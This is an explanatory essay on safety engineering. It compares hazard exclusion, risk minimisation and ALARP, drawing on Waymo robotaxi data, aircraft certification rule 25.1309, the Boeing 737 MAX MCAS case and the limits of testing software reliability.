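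### Zero risk, cost and displaced danger

No real system has zero risk, and critics sometimes conclude that excluding a hazard is only another name for making an accident unlikely. Suppose that a third design, C, cannot have B's accident if a supplier used the right alloy. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the supplier used the wrong one, and the accident would then happen about once in a million hours, the overall rate is about once in a billion hours, the same as the estimate for B. C is still better in one respect if someone can test the alloy before the system enters service, but otherwise it has little advantage. Participants in the seminar that Troubitsyna and colleagues describe similarly discussed whether "goal zero", the aim of having no accidents, should be an aspiration even if it is impossible, and noted that in practice there will be cost trade-offs.

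Cost is a more serious objection. At the estimated rate, B's accident adds 0.0001 per hour to the expected loss. A manufacturer that spent 0.001 per hour to exclude it would pay ten times what it saved on average, and the same money might prevent much more harm elsewhere. The expense makes sense only if the true rate is at least ten times the estimate, or if the loss is bad in some way that the figure of 100,000 does not measure.

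Excluding one hazard can also move the danger to someone else. A self-driving car that meets a situation it cannot handle often stops, which makes it less likely to hit anything, but it may then block a fire engine. According to Koopman and Widen, emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Nobody had definitively shown that any of these incidents hurt a person, though they did cause delays. Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school* that clusters of robotaxis stood motionless at intersections during a large power cut in the city in December 2025.

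Koopman and Widen respond by adding constraints, such as keeping other cars away from a road where one has already got stuck. Each constraint may be sensible, but it leaves the designer fewer options, and eventually there may be no design that satisfies them all.

### The dispute over self-driving cars

The objection that exclusion delays safer technology is easiest to test on self-driving cars, because human drivers kill so many people. American roads had 36,096 deaths in 2019 (Koopman, 2023). If automated cars were only 10% safer and replaced every human driver, they would prevent about 3,600 deaths a year. A regulator who held them back for five years until they were nearly perfect would have allowed about 18,000 avoidable deaths, although nobody could replace every car at once.

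A 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, popularised the idea that self-driving cars are good enough if they are 10% better than human drivers. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs robotaxis in several American cities, cites RAND's modelling as a reason not to wait for perfect technology.

Waymo now claims an improvement much larger than 10%. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The company calculates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death, compared with about 3 for its cars, a 95% reduction. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

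Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the government, and it published its methods in peer-reviewed journals. The main difficulty is deciding which human drivers to compare with. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. It also describes a "risk subsidy", in which modern equipment such as automatic emergency braking makes a car safer while the computer driver makes it less safe. A comparison with older cars would hide the computer driver's effect.

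Waymo adjusts its figures for location but not time of day, and its human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. But in a separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so newer equipment is unlikely to explain most of the difference. A 95% reduction is also large enough that a substantial error in the comparison would still leave a reduction.

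The evidence about deaths is weaker. Koopman and Widen give a national average of one death per 74 million miles, which implies three to four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. One or two deaths more or less would completely change the comparison. Waymo acknowledges it has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and for now it counts them with serious injuries.

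Waymo's record covers many versions of its software, and a bad update could put the same fault in every car at once, which does not normally happen with human drivers. Design B has the same kind of problem, since a good average so far gives limited information about a rare event that would affect the whole fleet.

#### Limits that an average cannot offset

Koopman and Widen accept that automated cars should be safer on average than human drivers, but they do not think this is enough. They imagine road deaths falling by half, but with every remaining victim a child getting on or off a school bus. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who thought a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians might be unacceptable, despite saving 900 lives overall.

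Koopman and Widen argue that a manufacturer should be held responsible for a negligent computer driver, just as a person is for their own negligence. The law does not let someone who has saved 1,000 lives kill one person, and courts do not excuse a driver who runs a red light because the driver has a good record. Someone who judges safety by average outcomes could reply that courts punish people partly to deter them, and that a manufacturer with fewer victims needs less deterrence. But exempting manufacturers from responsibility for negligence would give them less reason to fix known faults.

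A German government commission on the ethics of automated driving combined the two approaches in 2017. Under one of its rules, automated cars can be licensed only if they cause less harm than human drivers, a condition called a positive risk balance. Another rule permits unavoidable remaining risks if the balance is positive. The University of York explains that a system can meet this standard even if it performs slightly worse than a human in some cases. But a further rule forbids offsetting one victim against another in an unavoidable crash.

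Koopman and Widen suggest a similar constraint. Once the software predicts that the car will hit someone, it may try to reduce the harm, but it may not steer towards anyone who was not already in danger. A car heading for a tree would not be allowed to swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They concede that this probably would not minimise total harm, but defend it as a workable rule until people agree on a better one. They also expect such cases to be rare.

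Waymo's figures do not show the transfer of risk that Goodall worried about. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. However, these categories are too broad to reveal a new danger to a much smaller group, such as children at school buses.

American traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars passing such buses, including one that stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. In December 2025 Waymo recalled over 3,000 vehicles for a software fix, which it said had already reached every affected car in November. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration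 (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

One of the later incidents shows how hard it can be to enforce even a simple rule. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and there was no crash. A risk minimiser would ask whether human drivers break this rule more often than Waymo's cars do. NHTSA instead looks for a specific behaviour or design fault that it can link to a pattern of incidents,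 and it has not historically weighed such a defect against the vehicle's overall safety record, according to Koopman and Widen.

Waymo issued another recall in June 2026 after several cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

In a separate case in January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Thubron reports that the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact and that, according to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. A car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so the car had less than a fifth of the energy it would have had at 14 mph. If the model is right, that is good evidence that the car reacted better than a person would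 have, but it does not show whether 17 mph was a suitable speed outside a school when parents were dropping off children.

These cases weaken the objection about delay, because enforcing a limit did not require taking safer cars off the road. Waymo changed its software and kept driving. The objection would have been much stronger if regulators had demanded a guarantee beforehand that no Waymo car would ever pass a stopped school bus. Waymo could not have given one, and the public would have lost the reduction in serious crashes. For a new company without Waymo's record, though, an early launch may expose people to extra danger for benefits that never arrive. Koopman and Widen regard it as ethically controversial to impose such a risk on today's road users for the benefit of later ones.

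To reflect all this, Koopman and Widen propose in *Redefining Safety* that acceptable safety be defined as meeting a set of constraints, and that a safety case must show that the system meets them. A positive risk balance can be one of the constraints, alongside limits on particular risks or on patterns of harm. Koopman (2025) calls this "multi-constraint satisfaction rather than risk optimization". The designer discards every design that breaks any constraint, including those with too high an average risk, before optimising among the rest. The proposal leaves open who should set the constraints. Koopman and Widen want them to come from the people whom losses could affect, but passengers, pedestrians and firefighters may want different ones.

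### ALARP

British regulators use a middle position called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Koopman summarises it as reducing identified risks unless the cost is extreme. British practice usually adds an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Below that limit, a company may leave a risk in place only if reducing it further would cost far more than the improvement is worth.

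Suppose a safety measure costs c per hour and reduces the expected loss by r per hour. A risk minimiser adopts it if c is less than r. A designer determined to exclude the hazard adopts it whatever c is. Under ALARP, a designer adopts it unless c is more than k times r, where k is well above 1. The value of k is not universal, so 5 is used here as an illustration.

Removing B's accident saves 0.0001 per hour at the estimated rate. If the necessary change costs 0.0003 per hour, a risk minimiser would refuse it, since it costs three times what it saves. With k at 5, ALARP would require it. If the change costs 0.001 per hour, ALARP would not require it either. The extra margin works like a safety factor, protecting against an estimated rate up to five times too low, but not against one a hundred times too low, which was the original worry about B.

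ALARP leads to a sensible result for Waymo's school bus problem. A software fix is cheap compared with the cost of running thousands of robotaxis, so the company would have to make it however safe its cars were on average. It would not necessarily have to withdraw every car until violations stopped, since that could cause more deaths than it prevented. ALARP is less useful for dangers that nobody has identified. It is also harder to enforce than a simple limit, because the regulator has to judge costs as well as safety, and the company knows more about the costs.

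According to Koopman and Widen, American and European regulators instead use the criterion "absence of unreasonable risk". This also leaves room for judgement about what a society should tolerate. Outside the car industry, it is also common to combine strict requirements with estimates of risk. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five fields require deterministic guarantees against events judged unacceptable and use probabilities to assess the wider range of risks.

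## How aircraft certification treats catastrophic failures

Section 25.1309 of the American and European airworthiness standards covers the systems of a large aeroplane, such as its flight controls and hydraulics. Both versions limit the probability of a catastrophic failure condition, which must be extremely improbable, and add a strict rule that it must not result from a single failure. The current American text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which brought it close to the text in EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* of January 2020.

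A failure condition is an effect on the aeroplane or on people, whatever combination of failures and errors leads to it. Losing all hydraulic power, for example, is one condition with many possible causes. Regulators publish guidance on how to show compliance. The American guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), isn't binding, so a manufacturer can propose another method. EASA amended the European standards in *CS-25 Amendment 28* (2023), and its *Regular update of CS-25* (2026) proposes further changes, including some to the standards for safety assessment.

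### From functions to probability limits

The process starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aeroplane and its systems have to do, then work out what would happen if each function stopped or went wrong. They do this early, which is possible because losing the brakes, for example, has much the same consequences however the brakes work. They also look at combinations, since two failure conditions that are minor or major separately can be catastrophic together.

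Thrust reversers, which redirect a jet engine's thrust forwards to slow the aeroplane after landing, show why the assessment covers functions and not just parts. The aeroplane needs more runway if a reverser fails to deploy on landing, but it may become uncontrollable if one deploys in flight. That happened to a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991, and all 223 people aboard died.

The engineers then put each condition in a severity class, which determines how often it is allowed to occur and how rigorously they must develop the systems involved.

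| Severity class | Typical effects | Probability term | Approximate limit per flight hour | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, an overloaded crew, or a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million | B |
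| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 1 in 1 billion | A |

The limits are averages over the whole operating life of every aeroplane of the type. They are also approximate. The FAA may accept a calculated three in a billion as "on the order of" one in a billion, because data on component failures are rarely precise. For minor conditions it doesn't require a calculation.

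The permitted rate for catastrophic failures is 100 times lower than for hazardous ones, and the single-failure rule applies only to catastrophic failures. In the definition of catastrophic, "multiple" deaths means two or more, but the hazardous class allows fatal injuries to "a relatively small number" of people other than the flight crew. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic. The FAA refused, citing long practice and agreement with Europe. It also dropped a proposed note that would have defined a small number as one, after several manufacturers called this too restrictive. Applicants have interpreted the phrase differently depending on the size of the aeroplane and the fleet, and the FAA will continue to accept this.

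### Single failures and hidden failures

If the rules set only a probability limit, a manufacturer could rely on one extremely reliable part. Suppose an aeroplane would crash if a certain valve failed, and good data show that such valves fail once in 10 billion hours. That rate is a tenth of the limit, but the design is still unacceptable. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely the failure, and the result must not be catastrophic.

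Two ordinary valves could be acceptable if the aeroplane needs only one of them to work. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail during the same one-hour flight is (1/100,000)², or one in 10 billion. This is the same as for the single valve, but the aeroplane now survives the failure of either one.

The multiplication is valid only if the valves fail independently. The FAA therefore treats any set of failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent. A leak, a small fire, a lost power supply or a faulty shared sensor could disable both valves, as could the same mistake in designing or maintaining them. Engineers check each zone of the aeroplane to see which parts are close together. They also study outside events such as bird strikes and burst tyres, and look for errors that could affect every copy of a part.

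The FAA allows an applicant to disregard a single failure if any experienced person would unequivocally conclude that it would not happen, but it forbids using probabilities to reach that conclusion. Another exception covers failures that are catastrophic only in operating or environmental conditions that are extremely remote.

Section 25.1309(b), which contains the single-failure rule and the probability limits, exempts some dangerous failures. One is when an engine's rotor breaks apart and pieces escape the casing, where they can cut through almost anything in their path. Other regulations require precautions to reduce the damage. The section also exempts emergency exits and lighting. The FAA explains that evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities, so it prescribes particular design features or reliability tests instead.

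Regulators and manufacturers do not entirely agree on how rules should treat single failures. When the FAA wrote a related rule on how system failures affect the aeroplane's structure, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator argued for excluding single failures that an applicant could show to be extremely improbable. Boeing supported including all single failures. The FAA included them all, judging that the exclusion would reduce safety. The corresponding European rule does not explicitly mention single failures.

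A backup is also useless if it has already failed without anyone noticing. Suppose a backup fails silently about once in a million hours, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. Just before a check, the chance that it has failed is about one in a thousand. If the main system also fails once in a million hours, the chance that the aeroplane is left with neither is then about one in a billion per hour.

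But a different design could reach the same average while being much more dangerous for some passengers. If the backup is broken one time in a million, the main system could fail once in 1,000 hours and the average chance of catastrophe would still be one in a billion per hour. Anyone on an aeroplane with a broken backup would face a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe every hour.

The FAA acknowledged that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aeroplane with a hidden failure that could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. The 2024 rule adds limits for cases where two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The applicant must show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. Once a hidden failure is present, the remaining chance of catastrophe must be remote, or about one in 100,000 per hour.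 The hidden failures that could combine with a given active failure must have a total probability of no more than one in 1,000. These limits rule out the second design, even though its average risk is low enough.

### The origin of one in a billion

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA, the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. The authority concluded that severe accidents caused by systems should happen less than once in 10 million flight hours.

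At first the authority set no number for an individual catastrophic condition, since no single failure was supposed to cause one. It limited only the total. But checking the total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which proved onerous. The authority therefore assumed that an aeroplane has no more than 100 potentially catastrophic conditions and shared the total equally among them:

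limit per condition = (1/1,000,000 × 10%) ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

EASA gives the same derivation and says that the number 100 was "assumed, arbitrarily". Vincent (2021), in *Understanding 'one in a billion' in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours worldwide in the 1970s. If systems caused 10% of those accidents, the existing rate of system-caused accidents was four in 10 million hours. The target of one in 10 million would then be a fourfold improvement, whereas in the regulators' account it only matched what aviation had already achieved.

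Dividing the total target by 100 made certification easier, but meeting the limit for each condition doesn't guarantee meeting the total. An aeroplane with 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at the limit, would pass on every condition but exceed the total target by a factor of three. Adding up the probabilities of all the conditions, as nuclear designers do with accident sequences, would reveal the excess. Many conditions may be far below the limit, though, in which case the total could be well within the target even with 300 of them.

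### Testing the figure against the words

The regulations define an extremely improbable condition in words, as one that is not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Multiplying the rate of one in a billion per flight hour by the number of hours a type might fly gives an expected number of occurrences to compare with this definition. The table assumes an average flight of 1.5 hours and a single condition that occurs exactly at the limit.

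| Flights by all aeroplanes of the type | Flight hours | Expected occurrences | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 15 million | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 100 million | 150 million | 0.15 | 14% |
| 1 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 78% |

The numerical and verbal definitions agree well for an aircraft type that sells modestly. For a type that makes 100 million flights, the chance that the condition occurs is 14%, which is not negligible, but it is still reasonable to say that nobody anticipates it. At a billion flights the condition will probably occur, but this is an extreme case that would need about 20,000 aeroplanes making 50,000 flights each.

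The disagreement is much larger if many conditions are at the limit. With 100 of them, even the type that makes 100 million flights would have about 15 catastrophes. This follows from the original target, which allowed one system-caused accident in 10 million hours and was never meant to eliminate such accidents.

The FAA deals with this by giving the wording of the requirement priority over the number. It considers a calculated probability of one in a billion insufficient if experience indicates that the failure condition can occur. It describes the figures as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement for the kinds of failure that statistics can describe, not as goals for accident rates. In principle, then, a manufacturer expecting enormous sales should aim for a lower failure rate. To keep the chance of one condition at 1% over 1.5 billion hours, it would need a rate of about seven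 in a trillion per hour, some 150 times stricter than the usual limit. Probably no one could support such a figure with data.

The FAA defends keeping the old values by arguing that the resulting safety has been acceptable in service. That record is good evidence for the whole method, including backups, inspections and the single-failure rule. It is much weaker evidence that one in a billion is the right number, because nobody has run a comparable fleet with the same rules and a different limit.

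### Excluding catastrophes or limiting their rate

Section 25.1309 can be read as a rule that excludes hazards. Engineers must assume that each single failure will happen. The same test distinguishes helium from well-protected hydrogen. If the aeroplane survives the failure, that conclusion does not depend on how often the part fails. The wording for catastrophic conditions describes events that will not happen in the life of an aeroplane type, with the probability as supporting evidence.

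The requirement for catastrophic failures can also be read as a limit on risk. Two independent valves could still fail on the same flight, though this is unlikely. The whole severity table follows the logic of risk, because it allows less serious conditions to occur more often. An aeroplane that meets every requirement can still crash because its systems fail, as the original calculation assumed.

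Both readings are right about different parts of the regulation. The single-failure rule excludes catastrophe by blocking the path from any one failure to it, assuming engineers have classified the condition correctly and the backup is independent. The regulation excludes combinations of failures only in the weakest sense, by treating them as too unlikely to plan for, although the evidence for this is far better than it was for the *Titanic*. The treatment of hidden failures resembles ALARP, since designers must eliminate them "as far as practical".

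Under the regulation on thrust reversers, a manufacturer can show that the aeroplane can keep flying and land safely after a reverser deploys in flight, so that survival no longer depends on how often reversers deploy. Alternatively, it can take what EASA calls the "reliability option", which is to assume that deployment would be catastrophic and meet section 25.1309(b).

The regulation does not minimise risk under either reading. A manufacturer cannot justify a catastrophic condition that occurs once in 10 million hours by pointing to lower fuel costs, or to safer seats that would save more lives. A manufacturer that has met the requirements also does not have to look for a design with a lower expected loss.

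### Why software has no failure rate

The probability limits suit random failures, such as a valve wearing out. A mistake in a program is a systematic fault with no comparable rate, and every copy of the program contains it. Installing the same program in two computers therefore does not protect against the mistake, and the two copies must count as one under the single-failure rule.

Testers can rarely try every possible input. Two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, or about 18 billion billion. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. The behaviour of many programs also depends on what happened earlier in the flight. Very long test runs could in theory give a statistical failure rate, but demonstrating a rate as low as one in a billion hours would take an impractical amount of testing.

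Regulators rely on development assurance, which the FAA defines as the planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of a failure sets the assurance level, from A for catastrophic to E for no safety effect. EASA also lets a system's architecture count towards meeting the required level. For example, under the industry guidelines, two items that separate teams develop at level B can together support a function that needs level A.

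The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards organisation RTCA. It sets 71 objectives for software at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Many concern traceability. Developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They must also be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, which helps to expose functions that nobody asked for.

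The tests must exercise the code more thoroughly at higher levels. At level C they must run every statement. At level B they must also make every decision in the program come out both ways. At level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program opens an airship's gas valve if the pressure is high and the sensor is healthy, or if the pilot presses a button. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough. In the first test, the pressure is high, the sensor is healthy and the button is not pressed, so the valve should open. Changing only the pressure should keep it shut, and so should changing only the sensor. The fourth test repeats the one with the unhealthy sensor, but with the button pressed, and the valve should open.

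The calculated probability of a catastrophic condition covers the hardware but not the software. DO-178C does not equate level A with one failure in a billion hours, so an engineer cannot enter that figure for the program. Development assurance has to provide confidence in the software separately. This is a weak point in the argument for the one-in-a-billion figure, because a software mistake that leads to a catastrophe could make the true rate far higher than the calculated one, and the calculation would not reveal it.

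Critics of DO-178C also object that it prescribes activities, some of which suit only conventional software. Specialists from industry, NASA and the regulators have proposed a shorter alternative, the Overarching Properties. An applicant would have to show that a product has three of them:

- Intent: the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete, compared with what people actually need.
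- Correctness: the product does what the developers have defined, in all foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

For the airship computer, intent would fail if the written requirement contained the wrong conversion factor. Correctness would fail if the requirement was right but a programmer typed the wrong number. Innocuity would fail if leftover code from an older model could close the valve unexpectedly.

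The applicant could choose how to demonstrate the Overarching Properties, which makes the approach attractive for new technology. But a regulator would have to judge each argument individually, and two regulators might judge the same one differently, so the approach is less predictable than a checklist of 71 objectives. It also doesn't make intent easier to establish, because developers still have to compare a written definition with needs that perhaps nobody has fully written down.

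### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved a software function called MCAS, which Boeing had added because the new model's larger engines changed its handling in some manoeuvres. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

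MCAS used only one of the aeroplane's two sensors of this kind at a time. During development Boeing extended the function to lower speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time instead of 0.6. It could also act again after the pilots had corrected it. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

Boeing had considered unwanted activation in its functional hazard assessment, but classified it as major in normal flight. Its engineers assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board later reported that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not reproduced the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. In the accidents, the false reading also set off a stall warning and made instruments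 disagree, so the pilots had several confusing problems at once.

That classification removed most of the protection described above. A major condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 hours and to result from a single failure, and it needs less analysis. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, relying on one sensor would have broken the single-failure rule, however reliable the sensor was.

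MCAS responded to a high reading as its requirements specified. Investigators did not trace the crashes to a coding error, so more careful programming would not have helped. In the terms of the Overarching Properties, the software satisfied correctness, but the design did not satisfy intent. Development assurance includes checking the requirements, so in principle someone could have caught the mistake, but the people doing the checks worked from the same assumption about pilots.

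Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. These changes prevent a single false reading from starting the accident sequence, without relying on the crew to react quickly. They were feasible from the start, so the case does not show that excluding the hazard was too expensive or too difficult.

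Classification still depends on assumptions about pilots. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. If the warnings are recognisable and the necessary actions do not overload the crew, the analysis can assume that the crew will carry out those actions successfully. Applicants must verify that this assumption is reasonable, and the current guidance tells them to consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all. The guidance also implements a requirement, in a law Congress passed after the crashes, to document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly. An engineer can still misjudge what a surprised crew will do, and that error can lower a condition's classification by two classes.

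The regulator's approach also changed once the aeroplane was in service. After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for stopping unwanted tail movement, and let the aeroplane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In December 2018, about three months before the second crash, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. A new design with that forecast could not have been certified, but for the existing fleet the FAA was weighing how much risk to accept until the fix was ready.

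Authorities may revisit a safety assessment after an accident, but Vincent notes that in 2021 there was no systematic process for checking that its assumptions remained valid throughout the life of an aircraft type. Vincent proposes keeping assessments up to date and using the data that modern aircraft record to test their assumptions. That could reveal that a sensor fails more often than expected, or that crews respond more slowly than the designers assumed, before the two problems together cause a fatal accident.

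### How airlines manage risk

Airlines cannot exclude many hazards, such as storms, tired crews and short runways. They must run a safety management system, a process for finding hazards, assessing and reducing the risks, and checking whether the measures work. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended this requirement to commuter and on-demand operators, commercial air tours and some manufacturers. The FAA describes the aim as "a proactive approach to managing safety".

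A common tool is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, publishes an example with five levels of each. If an airline's flight data showed that crews often touch down too far along a short, wet runway, the safety team might rate an overrun as unlikely but possible, and its worst credible outcome as catastrophic. In ICAO's example, that combination is intolerable, so the airline would have to act, perhaps by training crews or refusing to land there in heavy rain. If these measures made an overrun very unlikely, the risk would become tolerable, and managers could accept it.

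An airline can openly decide to accept the risk of a catastrophe, knowing what the alternatives cost. Certification does not let a manufacturer do this for a catastrophic failure condition. The airline's estimates of likelihood are also much rougher than certification's figure of one in a billion, and its risk matrix can hide large differences. If one level covers everything from one in 10,000 flights to one in a million, two hazards can have the same rating although one is a hundred times as frequent. Dividing a hazard into several narrower ones can also make each look tolerable while the total risk stays the same.

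The looser method suits an airline better than a designer. An airline sees late touchdowns every week, long before one ends in an overrun, and it can change a procedure within days and check whether landings improve. The designer of a flight control system has to get the design right before any such record exists, and a mistake will be in every aeroplane delivered. The manufacturers covered by the 2024 rule now have to use both methods, meeting fixed requirements before certification and managing risk afterwards.

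## Why testing cannot show that a failure is rare enough

The designer of a flight control system could run it for a long time before certification and count the failures. A fault in a program causes a failure only when particular circumstances trigger it, so if those circumstances arise at random, failures occur at some average rate per hour.

Two papers from 1993 concluded that nobody could test software for long enough to show that it meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They are Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

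### The length of the test

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is

P(no failure in n hours) = e^(−λn)

A system exactly at the limit, failing once in a billion hours on average, would get through a billion-hour test without failing 37% of the time, so passing such a test is weak evidence that a system is better than the limit. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system at the limit would pass only 5% of the time. This takes about 3 billion hours (λn ≈ 3), or about 342,000 years. With 1,000 copies running at once, it would take about 342 years. If one copy failed during that time, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, with no further failures allowed.

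Littlewood and Strigini asked how long a system that has not failed yet will keep running. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from what an observer believes before the test and updates it with the results. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for n hours without failure has an n/(n + t) chance of surviving another t hours. It therefore has an even chance of surviving another n hours. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without failure, or roughly 115,000 years, and a 95% chance requires 19 billion hours.

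The rule of thumb is consistent with the figure of 3 billion hours. After 3 billion clean hours, Littlewood and Strigini's observer would also be 95% sure that the rate was below one in a billion. A billion hours looks like a lighter requirement only because it gives even odds.

Much less demanding targets also require a lot of testing. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites a calculation that a company would need 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving car is no worse. Waymo's cars had driven almost that far by June 2026, but with many versions of the software.

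### Attempts to shorten it

Some systems can be tested faster than they run in real use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second, they could show the reliability aviation requires in about 16 months. But a flight control system takes in ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that speed would be no faster than real flight.

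Fixing each fault as it appears also improves reliability more and more slowly. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, while each later one takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a military-style command and control system, the total running time at the 40th failure was about 22 times the average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in six experimental programs to the reliability aviation needs, and found that the last fault that had to be fixed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

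Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If the versions failed as independently as two separate valves, two that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together only once in 10 billion hours. But people tend to make similar mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing cannot show that joint failures are rare enough for aviation either. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still have about a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure.

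### What a test result assumes

Even a long enough test supports a claim about the failure rate only if several assumptions hold. Testers must choose inputs at random, in the proportions the system will encounter in service. Bishop and colleagues warn, for example, against using summer driving to predict safety in winter. Testers also need a reliable way to tell whether each output was a failure. For a flight control system, this may require a second way of calculating the right answer, which can have faults of its own.

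Past performance is also a reliable guide only if future operation resembles it. A program that slowly fills its memory may run perfectly for 1,000 hours and fail in the next ten. Software updates, new routes and attacks by hackers can also make an old record misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these conditions hard to meet even for a target of one failure in 1,000 demands (occasions on which the system has to act).

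One response is to avoid relying on software so heavily. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear industry guidelines that did not allow a safety analysis to assume that critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant then needs other protection to meet its overall safety target. This approach is harder to apply to an aeroplane that needs its flight control computers at every moment.

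### Confidence that there is nothing to find

The even-odds rule applies to an observer who knows nothing else about the system. Engineers usually know a lot about conventional software, because they have checked its requirements, read its code and traced the code to the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that classical assurance uses this work to justify confidence that the system contains few or no faults.

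A fault here means anything in the software that could make it violate a safety requirement in its intended use. A system with no such faults will never violate a safety requirement in that use, however long it runs. Researchers call the strength of an engineer's belief that a particular system has no such faults the probability of perfection. This probability expresses the engineer's uncertainty, since the system either has a fault or does not.

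Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, connects this belief to failures. If p is the probability of perfection, then

P(failure on a demand) = (1 − p) × P(failure on a demand, if there is a fault)

Suppose a nuclear regulator wants no more than one failure in 1,000 demands. If it assumes that the software has a fault, testing must show that the software meets that limit, but if it is 90% confident that the software has no fault, testing only has to show that a faulty version would fail no more than once in 100 demands.

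This is not enough to show that an aeroplane meets the limit of one failure in a billion hours. Even if tests showed that a faulty system would fail only once in 10,000 hours, engineers would have to be 99.999% sure that the system had no faults. Rushby found no credible combination of failure rate and confidence that would meet the limit.

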